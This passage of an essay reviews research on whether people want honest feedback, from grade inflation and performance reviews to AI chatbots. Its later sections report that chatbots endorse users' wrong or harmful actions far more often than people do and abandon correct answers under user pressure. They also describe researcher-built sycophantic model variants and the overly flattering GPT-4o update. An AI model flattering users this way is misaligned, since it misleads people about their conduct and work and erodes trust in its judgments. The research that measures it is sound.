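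When a draft was available, the assistants were 10.8 percentage points more likely to give feedback, and they wrote about 40 characters more. Students found the comments about as useful as those written without AI (difference −0.01, standard error 0.06). Experts generally preferred the AI-assisted comments because they were more specific.

These ratings suggest that students got more feedback without finding it less useful, but the ratings are weak evidence that students want to hear where they went wrong. Researchers had ratings for only some of the comments, and a student could find a comment useful because it reassured her. Mahinpei and colleagues cite earlier research in which students strongly preferred specific feedback that they could act on, but that is only what students say they want. A better test would let students choose, once their grades were final, between a comment on their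 mistakes and one on their strengths.

### What lenient grades cost later

A student who rates her teacher in December cannot know how the course will affect her earnings ten years later. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) linked high school records from Los Angeles and Maryland to later records of college attendance and earnings. Students whose teachers generally gave higher grades later had lower test scores, were less likely to finish high school or go to college, and earned less.

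Teachers who were lenient about passing students, by contrast, made their students less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate, with little effect on their lives in the long run. So an undeserved pass can help a student who might otherwise drop out, but students in no danger of failing may work less if they get an A they didn't earn.

Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more generous with grades lowers students' lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching, apparently in total across all her students. If she taught 100 students a year, each would lose about $2,100 over a lifetime, too little for anyone to notice or trace to one teacher. Students therefore have almost no chance to correct their immediate rating of a teacher in hindsight.

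### Harvard limits its A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to limit A grades in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four. A course with 100 students can give 24 As, and a seminar of ten can give six. The rule takes effect in fall 2027, although a dean has urged teachers to follow it early, as The Harvard Crimson reports in *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026).

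The philosopher Susanna Rinard voted for Harvard's cap on A grades because she thought grades would otherwise become meaningless. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) reports that the share of students getting an A in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. Across the college, econlife (2026) reports, the share of As had already fallen from 60.2% to 53.4% before the vote.

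Some objections to the limit concern how students would treat each other, not accuracy. *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026) describes fears that premedical students will feed one another wrong answers, though Yu expects hard assignments to keep students working together. Critics of a similar proposal at Yale also worry that it would turn students against each other (The College Fix, *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other*, 2026).

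The Harvard Crimson's editorial board makes a better argument in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), that the limit can itself make grades wrong. A common standard, the board argues, does not require every course to have the same share of As. Mathematics 55, for example, attracts only students with exceptional preparation, and more than a fifth of them may do excellent work. If an A means "excellent", the limit would then force the teacher to give some of them a false grade, although the old grades were the false ones if an A means "among the best in this class". A student who opposes the limit may therefore still want an accurate grade, but one that measures whether the work is excellent rather than how it ranks in the class.

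### When students choose and rate the people who grade them

Achen and Courant (2009) point out in *What Are Grades Made Of?* that a teacher who grades a little more softly than students expect loses nothing and makes them happy. Strict grading can hurt the teacher, because colleges use student ratings to decide whom to promote, and a small department that loses students may lose funding or close. Managers who need their staff's goodwill are similarly tempted to be lenient. Strict grades produce transcripts that employers can trust, but that benefit is spread over the whole college, so no single teacher has much reason to grade strictly.

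This pressure can raise grades even when students don't demand generous ones. In 2008, Cornell's College of Agriculture and Life Sciences began publishing each teacher's average rating online to help students choose courses. *Online Posting of Teaching Evaluations and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2014) found that the policy had little effect on which courses students took. But ratings went up, and the policy contributed to higher grades. Teachers may have become more generous because their ratings were now public.

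A college can require all its teachers to be stricter, as Wellesley did, but it then has the same problem with other colleges. Wellesley's applicants, students and recent graduates worried that lower grades would disadvantage them against people from other colleges, and their concerns put pressure on the college to reverse the policy. A student could want every college to grade strictly and still not want hers to be the only one.

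## Do employees want honest performance reviews?

A performance review includes a rating, which can determine an employee's bonus or promotion, and comments meant to help her do her job better. She may therefore want frank comments and a generous rating, as students often do. Unlike a teacher, who usually parts from her students at the end of term, a manager has to keep working with the employee after the review.

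### How generous company ratings are

Leniency is a tendency to rate people higher than their work deserves, and compression is a tendency to give everyone nearly the same rating. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites research in which 60% to 70% of employees received one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. At the drug company Merck in the 1980s, the vast majority of employees were in the top five of 13 rating categories, and most of them were in just three of those five.

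In *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel compared personnel records from six large companies. In five groups of employees, managers chose among five ratings.

| Employees | Bottom two ratings | Middle rating | Top two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at a US service company | 0.8% | 17.1% | 82.2% |
| Non-managers at an Italian bank | 2.7% | 14.4% | 83.0% |
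| A European service company | 2.7% | 42.2% | 55.1% |
| A European drug company | 2.7% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| Office staff at Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker | 4.2% | 81.3% | 14.5% |

Low ratings were rare everywhere, but the companies differed in how often they gave high ones. Fokker's office staff mostly got the middle rating, which looks more like compression than leniency.

These figures alone cannot show that the ratings were wrong, because a company that hires carefully and dismisses its weakest staff may have few bad employees left. In all six companies, people with better ratings also earned more and were more likely to be promoted, which is some evidence that the ratings were accurate. The evidence is only partial, because a high rating can itself lead to a raise even if the employee didn't deserve it.

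Better evidence on generous managers comes from a Scandinavian service company with about 13,000 workers. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that some supervisors there gave much higher ratings than others to employees of similar quality. Their teams also did better on objective measures, which leniency alone would not explain, and the generous supervisors themselves earned more. The researchers conclude that high ratings partly reflect good management.

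An employee at this company therefore had two reasons to want a generous supervisor. A year with one of the most generous supervisors, instead of one of the least generous, raised her expected future earnings by the equivalent of 6% to 12% of a year's salary. She might also do better work under a generous supervisor. Wanting one would be only weak evidence that she wanted a false verdict.

### Why managers inflate ratings

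Some managers inflate ratings to help people they like or to avoid an argument. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) analyze how a company should respond if it knows that supervisors play favorites. The company can make pay depend less on performance, follow bureaucratic rules, or attach wages to jobs instead of people. It can also check each supervisor's decisions, but this can create "yes men" who report what they think the person checking wants to hear.

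Golman and Bhatia show that even a manager who wants to be accurate can inflate ratings. In their example, Alice manages employees whose competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. Her impressions of their work include random error with a standard deviation of 6, and she minds underrating someone six times as much as overrating them by the same amount. Barry's work looks to her like a 60 and Bob's like a 40.

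1. Alice knows that luck affects what she sees, so she moves both estimates toward the average. Her best guesses are 56.4 for Barry and 43.6 for Bob.
2. She then adds 5.1 points to each, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that she has rated the person too low. Because she minds that mistake six times as much, it now weighs the same with her as the six-in-seven chance that she has rated them too high.
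3. Barry gets 61.5 and Bob gets 48.7.

The first step compresses the ratings and the second inflates them. If Alice rated a large workforce this way, about 79% would score above the true average of 50. Weak employees would gain most, getting an average of 8.7 extra points at a true competence of 40 but only 1.5 at 60. None of these employees has asked for flattery, so the inflation is poor evidence that employees want inflated ratings.

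The model predicts that leniency will grow when managers know less about an employee's work or care more about sparing her an unfair rating. Golman and Bhatia cite field research that fits both predictions, with more lenient ratings when information is scarce and when manager and employee are close. But in an experiment described in *How Control System Design Affects Performance Evaluation Compression* (2016), more accurate information led managers to distinguish more between strong and weak employees only when the outcomes of the evaluation were transparent.

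Some companies limit how many employees can get each rating. Managers then can't give everyone a high rating, but they can still favor particular people. In a study of one such system, summarized by the American Accounting Association, employees who had worked longer with their supervisor got higher ratings, and those whose age differed more from their supervisor's got lower ones.

### Do people want more criticism than they get?

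Employees often say they want honest performance reviews. In a survey of 899 employees, 72% said they lacked critical feedback from their managers and that it would help their careers. In a separate survey across 53 countries, only 5% believed their managers gave candid, critical feedback. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) cites both surveys and examines why people withhold criticism that others seem to want.

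In an initial field test on a university campus, a researcher with a visible mark on her face, such as smeared lipstick or a line of red marker across her nose, talked to passersby and handed them a survey. Of 212 eligible participants, 155 later said they had noticed the mark, but only four of them (2.6%) had told her about it. The remaining 57 participants said they had not noticed, though the researchers suspect some were avoiding an awkward conversation.

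Participants explained that they had not wanted to seem rude or to embarrass her. They mentioned that telling her might help in only 3% of their comments. When asked how much someone in her position would want to know, they guessed 5.7 out of 10 on average.

The researchers then ran five experiments comparing how much people wanted feedback with how much others thought they wanted it.

| Situation | Participants | What the giver thought the receiver wanted | What receivers wanted |
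|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined problems at work | 721 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| A real mistake they remembered | 398 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Live feedback between friends, roommates or partners | 100 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| A remembered mistake that nobody had mentioned | 561 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Practice for a speech contest | 204 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

The scores are out of 10. In the experiment on unmentioned mistakes, the giver's score comes from people who guessed without help. Guesses rose to 5.8 among participants who first imagined making the mistake themselves, but only to 5.1 among those who imagined that someone else would break the news. Apparently, the problem was more that people overlooked how useful their comments would be than that they dreaded making them.

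People underestimated how much others wanted feedback, especially when the problem was serious. For minor problems at work, such as a sweat stain, they guessed that receivers' desire for feedback was 7.0, while receivers rated it 7.8. For serious problems, such as rude emails or repeated errors, they guessed 5.3, while receivers rated it 7.6. An employee may therefore hear about a stain on her shirt but not about her rude emails.

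The live experiments make it less likely that receivers only thought they wanted criticism and regretted it when it came. Among the close pairs, 86% of receivers said they would choose to get the feedback, even though they already knew its topic. Only 48% of givers would choose to give it. Receivers valued the comments about as much afterwards as they had expected to. In the speech contest, they wanted feedback more as it approached, and found it slightly more valuable than they had predicted.

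Immediately afterward, receivers rated their critics much more favorably than cancer patients rated the less optimistic doctor. But the criticism was easier to take, because the receivers could fix the problem, and in the speech contest they could win $50 by doing so. The speakers also heard more positive comments (about 5.5) than negative ones (about 3.9). Someone may want to know that she speaks too fast but not that she is the weakest speaker on her team.

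In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) tested whether people also exaggerate the social harm of honesty. They randomly assigned participants to be honest, to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated. The honest group had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days (Chicago Booth, *Why we should teach people how to lie*). Other participants only imagined following the instructions. In another experiment, people gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer together than participants expected (UChicago News, *People can afford to be more honest than they think*).

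The participants could still choose their words and subjects, and those who had to be honest for a few days had an excuse for it that a manager doesn't have. Honesty also helps less when the listener can't use it. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) gives the example of telling someone you dislike their gift, which can hurt them and harm the relationship for no good reason.

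Believing that someone is honest may be valuable in itself. *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate* (Le et al., 2025) found that perceived honesty was good for couples even when partners misjudged how honest the other was being. A convincing flatterer could therefore get some of the credit people mean to give for honesty.

### Moving away from harsh colleagues

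Employees can avoid honest reviews by spending less time with the people who give them. In *Shopping for Confirmation* (2016), Green, Gino and Staats studied about 250 employees of a food processing company in the western United States. Each December from 2012 to 2014, employees rated themselves and one another. Each January they listed the colleagues they worked with.

Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from their list the next year if that colleague had rated them lower than they had rated themselves. If their job forced them to keep working with the colleague, they instead sought new contacts who had little connection to their usual group. Employees who did this performed worse over the following year.

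The company could not assign harsh reviews at random, so other explanations remain possible. A low rating may mean that two people already work badly together, and either may be the one who pulls away. An employee whose work is getting worse might also receive harsh reviews, lose contacts and perform badly the next year without any of these causing the others.

An experiment with 305 students dealt with some of these problems. Each student wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. A partner then scored it two points higher or lower than the student had. Later the students chose whether to seek the partner's advice in a trivia game. About 70% did so after the higher score, and 56% after the lower one.

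Both scores differed from the student's own by the same amount, so a student who cared only about accuracy would have had as much reason to doubt a partner who overrated her story as one who underrated it. The students also found the lower score more threatening, and this sense of threat statistically accounted for their reluctance to seek advice. In another experiment, students who first had a chance to affirm their self-worth did not find the lower score threatening, and they kept the relationship.

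Still, more than half of the students wanted advice from a partner who had just marked them down. Those who didn't may have assumed the partner disliked them, which is a reasonable concern when choosing a teammate.

Francesca Gino is also an author of *Just Letting You Know*. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. *Just Letting You Know* lists her as contributing to its ideas and writing, not its data. *Shopping for Confirmation* is a conference poster that doesn't list each author's contributions, so its results need more caution until other researchers replicate them.

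An employee can sincerely ask for criticism and still avoid critics. When she asks, she is probably thinking of mistakes she can fix. But a colleague who rates her is judging how good she is, and she can avoid that colleague without deciding that she dislikes honesty. She can have lunch with someone else and tell herself that the colleague was never much help.

Lenient ratings probably make this worse. Suppose an employee deserves a 3 out of 5, but her manager has given her a 4 every year and she believes it. A colleague who accurately gives her a 3 will seem harsh. At the US service company in the table, where 82% of managers got a 4 or a 5, a 3 would also have put her near the bottom.

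### Who asks for criticism, and in front of whom

People seem to want more criticism as they gain experience. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, found that beginners sought and responded to praise, while experts sought and responded to criticism. For example, beginning French students preferred an instructor who would emphasize their strengths, while advanced students were more interested in one who would point out their mistakes.

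Finkelstein and Fishbach attribute the difference to what each group needs to know. Beginners are still deciding whether to commit, and they take praise as a sign that the effort is worthwhile. Experts have already committed, so they take criticism as a sign that they have further to go. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people avoid bad news to protect their motivation.

New employees may also prefer encouragement for the simpler reason that it gives them more useful information. A beginner makes so many mistakes that hearing about one more tells her little, and she may learn more from hearing what she got right. An expert makes few mistakes and may not be able to find them alone, so criticism may be more useful to her.

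Asking for criticism can also be embarrassing. In *Feedback as an Individual Resource* (1983), Ashford and Cummings distinguish asking for feedback directly from watching how others react. Asking may reveal that an employee is unsure of herself or draw attention to a failure. Watching avoids this embarrassment, but she has to interpret what she sees, and a manager's silence can mean approval or a reluctance to complain. So an employee may badly want her manager's opinion even if she never asks for it.

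The fear of looking weak may be exaggerated. In a 1991 study of managers, Ashford and Tsui found that those who sought negative feedback understood more accurately how others saw their work, and that their bosses, subordinates and peers thought them more effective. These colleagues thought managers who sought positive feedback were less effective. But good managers may be more willing to ask for criticism, so a struggling employee who asks for it might not make the same impression.

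### Does criticism improve performance?

The practical argument for honest reviews is that people do better work after hearing them. Abi-Esber and colleagues found some support for this in their speech contest. Speakers who received more constructive comments, meaning specific suggestions for improvement, raised their scores more between practice and the final speech (a correlation of 0.23). But weaker speakers received more of these comments and had more room to improve, so some of them might have caught up anyway.

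The best-known evidence on this question is a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, which combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance from experiments comparing people who received feedback with people who didn't. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 66% of those who got none. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse.

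Kluger and DeNisi found that whether feedback was positive or negative did not explain why it succeeded in some cases and failed in others. They proposed that its effect depends on where it directs a person's attention. Feedback works better when it keeps the person focused on the task, for instance by showing them the correct answer. It works less well when it makes them think about themselves, which praise can do as easily as an insult.

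Later reviews suggest that useful detail matters. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. Feedback that explained what to do, and why, helped far more than simple rewards or punishments. The gains may be smaller at work. Smither, London and Reilly (2005) reviewed 24 studies that followed people after they received ratings from colleagues, subordinates and supervisors, and found that improvements were generally small.

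An employee who learns in her annual review that her rating is a 3 may spend the rest of the meeting wondering what it means for her pay, and barely hear the advice about her emails. Pulakos's *Background to the Debate* recounts a 2015 conference of industrial psychologists where panelists debated whether companies should abolish ratings. Abolishing them might help employees listen to criticism. But managers would still have to decide who gets a raise, and an employee who was passed over would have less chance of finding out why.

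## How do people respond when an AI judges them or their work?

When researchers compared chatbots' advice with advice from people, the chatbots were much more lenient, even though they lack one of the reasons people have to be lenient. A manager who criticizes an employee has to face her again the next morning, but an AI assistant has no working relationship to protect, and a user who dislikes its verdict can close the window.

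### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models three kinds of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, on Reddit or in advice columns
- 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

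On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position. That rate ranged from 22% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. Journalists have interpreted this figure differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view, while Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that models were twice as likely.

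The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. In an earlier preprint, Cheng and colleagues list the counts for each model. Among answers that clearly took a side on the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, and the models were more than twice as likely to approve. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 51% of the time, while the human rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts where the community blamed the writer. The gap there is 51 points, but a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49% covers both sets of prompts, so it is presumably an average of the two gaps. Semafor's "twice as likely" roughly fits the advice requests, but Semafor applies it to the Reddit posts.

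These rates also leave out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority for both people and models. Across all answers to the advice requests, models openly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people. Models openly disapproved only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. The gap between models and people was therefore larger for disapproval than for endorsement.

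### What a favorable verdict does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The first two used imagined Reddit disputes like those described earlier, with an approving or disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

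| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
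| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The verdict affected what people thought of themselves more than what they thought of the chatbot. It also affected what they wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

People changed their minds roughly half as much about their own conflicts as about the first set of imagined ones. They already knew a lot about their own quarrels and had probably made up their minds long before, so one more opinion influenced them less. The students who underreacted to reports about their quiz scores behaved similarly.

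In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. The experiment therefore does not compare a flatterer with an honest evaluator. The researchers also chose conflicts in which either side could have a point, and a participant who had behaved well would have been right to give the disapproving chatbot a low score. Its rated quality was less than half a point lower, a surprisingly small loss for a chatbot that blamed people for eight rounds regardless of the facts.

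The imagined disputes are a better test because their disapproving reply matched the community's verdict. They still lack a neutral reply for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Participants also could not easily tell which chatbot was biased. In their comments, about 7% of those who had used the approving chatbot and about 8% of those who had used the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased.

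### A kinder way to say "you were wrong"

The first experiment also varied tone, and approval's 0.64-point advantage in rated quality applies to replies in a plain, machine-like tone. We can also use the preprint's estimates to calculate the advantage of approval when the reply sounds like a close friend.

| Effect of an approving verdict on | Plain tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.22 |
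| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |

When the AI's reply was friendly, people rated an unfavorable verdict almost as highly as a favorable one and trusted the AI's integrity just as much. The friendly tone did not make them take the verdict less seriously. If this result holds up, an assistant could give bad news in a friendly way with little loss in ratings or trust.

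Only the difference in trust in the AI's integrity remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The other differences could be due to chance. The friendly replies also differed from the plain ones in content as well as tone. In one dispute, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had just had a miscarriage. The plain reply said that such insensitivity might be why she was not close to his family. The friendly reply left this out and added that he would handle things better next time. Participants may have rated the plain reply lower because of the insult rather than the verdict.

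Cancer patients who watched videos of two equally empathetic doctors still preferred the more optimistic one. Kindness may do less to soften the news that no treatment remains than the news that a person owes someone an apology.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of agreement in another way in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a study of conversations about politics. People enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly because the chatbots validated them, but their opinions became more extreme mainly because the chatbots gave them one-sided facts. An assistant could in principle validate people without giving them one-sided facts, for example by acknowledging why someone cares about gun control and then describing the evidence on both sides.

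People can also accept opposition from a chatbot. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 1,035 Americans chat with a bot that argued against their most polarized political view. Some bots were firm and direct, while others showed more acceptance of the participant's position. On average, participants held more moderate views afterwards. Because all the bots disagreed with the participants, Hruschka and Appel could compare ways of delivering disagreement without changing the bot's side.

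### An assistant that puts accuracy first

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. They told the accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. The default version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns, but only very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of facts.

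The four versions each answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge. When a simulated user kept pushing them toward a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer to 82% of questions by the end of the conversation, compared with 60% for the default version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then talked with one of the four versions about whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The accuracy-first version also scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

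Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. If people simply wanted as much agreement as possible, the strongly sycophantic version should have scored highest on every measure. One reason it did not may be that the default was already very agreeable. In tests with written questions, the default agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a neutral model. Its ratings were also already near the top of the scale, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

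These ratings are weak evidence that people dislike accuracy. Whether a four-day week should be standard is a matter of opinion, so participants were rating an assistant that challenged their views, not one that corrected their mistakes. The accuracy scores came from a separate test that participants never saw. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and content together. The accuracy-first version may have seemed less respectful because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed.

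Many people do seem to prefer agreement on matters of opinion. In a larger experiment, 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned personalities and opinions (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*). They consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. This can be partly reasonable, since someone who believes her own view is correct has some reason to think that an assistant that shares it has good judgment.

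The accuracy-first version received lower ratings, but participants changed their stated opinion about as often with either version, in about 37% of discussions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the default. Losing confidence may be useful for people who were overconfident, though they are unlikely to enjoy it.

### Feedback on people's own writing

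A second group of 198 people wrote two emails each, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They had to get feedback from one of the four versions at least twice before handing in a final draft, but were not supposed to ask it to write the email.

People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, while those who used the other versions added seven to nine. But the final emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions. An AI grader scored them from 0 to 5, and scores rose by about 0.3 points on average. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, which left little room for better feedback to improve them. A strict reader might help more with a harder task, such as fixing the ending of a novel.

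Naveed and Fain's respect and satisfaction ratings come from the policy discussions, not from the people who revised emails, so they don't measure how people feel when an accuracy-first assistant criticizes their writing.

The researchers also tested whether the assistants' feedback depended on what users said about the work. They asked each one for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Another model judged which feedback was more positive. If the remark made no difference, the feedback given with it would be judged more positive 50% of the time.

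| The user's remark | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" it | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I really dislike" it | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| "I did not write" it | 48.0% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 37.6% |

The numbers are the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the remark made the feedback more positive, not how large the change was. The default version became more positive in response to "I really like" at least as often as the two sycophantic versions did. Even the accuracy-first version gave harsher feedback in about 93% of comparisons when the user expressed dislike.

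Suppose the writer from the earlier sections shows her story to an ordinary assistant and mentions that she likes it. The assistant will probably give her kinder feedback than if she hadn't said so. She sees only one reply, so she can't tell that her remark influenced it, and she may rate it highly because it seems to confirm her opinion.

### Liking an assistant and learning from it

People can distinguish an assistant they like from one that teaches them something, at least when researchers ask about both. Hall and Hart (2026), in a study of 438 people published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, found that participants liked an agreeable chatbot more but felt they had learned more from a challenging one. A company choosing between the two based on user ratings would therefore pick a different chatbot depending on whether it asked users if they liked it or if they learned anything.

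Other evidence suggests that people prefer agreeable assistants more for their comfort than for their advice. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel validated (0.73), but about the same for practical information. In the team's experiment with three unlabeled assistants, people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

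People may misjudge what they have learned. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 24 beginners to find faults in machine learning models with help from a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. With the highly sycophantic chatbot, participants were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time relying on unhelpful answers. Most did not notice that it was excessively sycophantic. The study was small, but unlike the experiments on quarrels, it could test whether users reached the right answer, because the faults in a model do not depend on what the chatbot says.

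Sycophancy can make users trust an assistant less. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions with help from ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. After a few questions, they could choose whether to keep using it. Those with the sycophantic version trusted it less, both in what they said and in how they used it. However, participants could check the assistant's answers, and someone asking whether she was unfair to her sister cannot easily do that.

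These results fit the theory that people often reward flattery because they mistake it for accuracy. When people can check the answers, an assistant that repeats their errors looks incompetent. But Bo and colleagues' results with beginners show that the errors also have to be easy to spot. Someone who doesn't understand a subject well enough to notice bad advice may keep trusting it even when the facts are available.

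### Three weeks with the same assistant

To test whether people tire of a flattering assistant over time, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing or considering something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that automatic approval could do harm.

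Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. Their sense of being understood grew during that time, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Over twelve conversations, participants had plenty of chances to notice that the assistant always took their side. They may have noticed and enjoyed it anyway, or concluded that they were usually right. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody told participants how the assistant worked or asked them to predict how their decisions would turn out. Participants also gave their ratings right after each conversation, so the ratings could miss regret that came much later, such as regret over giving up a friendship on the assistant's advice.

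The benefits mostly ended with the conversation. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one did not make people feel better understood by other humans or improve their general emotional well-being. People who used the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. They also came to see the assistant and their friends as closer to equal sources of personal advice.

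It also did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports the opposite result from experiments with short political conversations. Perhaps the effect is strongest right after a chatbot praises someone's political views, and fades after they discuss personal topics such as sleep and family.

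Participants could not switch assistants during the three weeks, so the study does not show which one they would have kept choosing. They could drop out, but those with the challenging assistant were not significantly more likely to do so. About 16% of all participants with an assistant did not finish. The researchers paid a bonus for completing every session, so people may have stayed for the money, but evidently they could tolerate the challenging assistant.

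### Does it matter that the judge is a machine?

People might care less about a machine's opinion of them than about a person's. A chatbot cannot admire a writer or think less of her, so its praise may mean less to her and its criticism may hurt less.

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin and colleagues (2022) studied how people react when a company accepts or rejects them, for example when they apply for a service. People responded less warmly to an acceptance if an algorithm had made the decision rather than a human. When the decision was a rejection, it made much less difference who had decided. Yalcin and colleagues argue that people like to see an acceptance as a sign of their own merit, which is easier when a person has made the decision, but explain away a rejection whoever makes it.

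In their second experiment on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Both groups saw the same AI-generated replies. The human label raised rated quality by 0.64 points, the intention to return by 0.67 and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) similarly found that AI-written messages can make people feel heard, but less so when people know an AI wrote them.

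People trusted the AI less, but labeling the verdict as coming from an AI did not significantly change how much it influenced them. When they believed the approval came from a machine, they became about as sure that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to apologize, as when they believed it came from a person.

A user who says she doesn't fully trust a chatbot's praise may therefore be telling the truth but still underestimate how much it affects her. Approval also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This would give a machine's approval more influence than a person's if people assume that software has no reason to take sides.

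### The protest over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which it had briefly made even more flattering in an April update. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, reporting that the share of sycophantic replies in tests designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained on Reddit and elsewhere that the new model was cold and curt, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. A week later it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that its tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

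The protest has an advantage over the experiments because these users had spent months with GPT-4o on matters important to them, and they asked to have it back after trying a replacement. Some were willing to pay for it. They also chose before they knew the next verdict, so their choice was closer to an advance choice than a thumbs up after a flattering answer would be.

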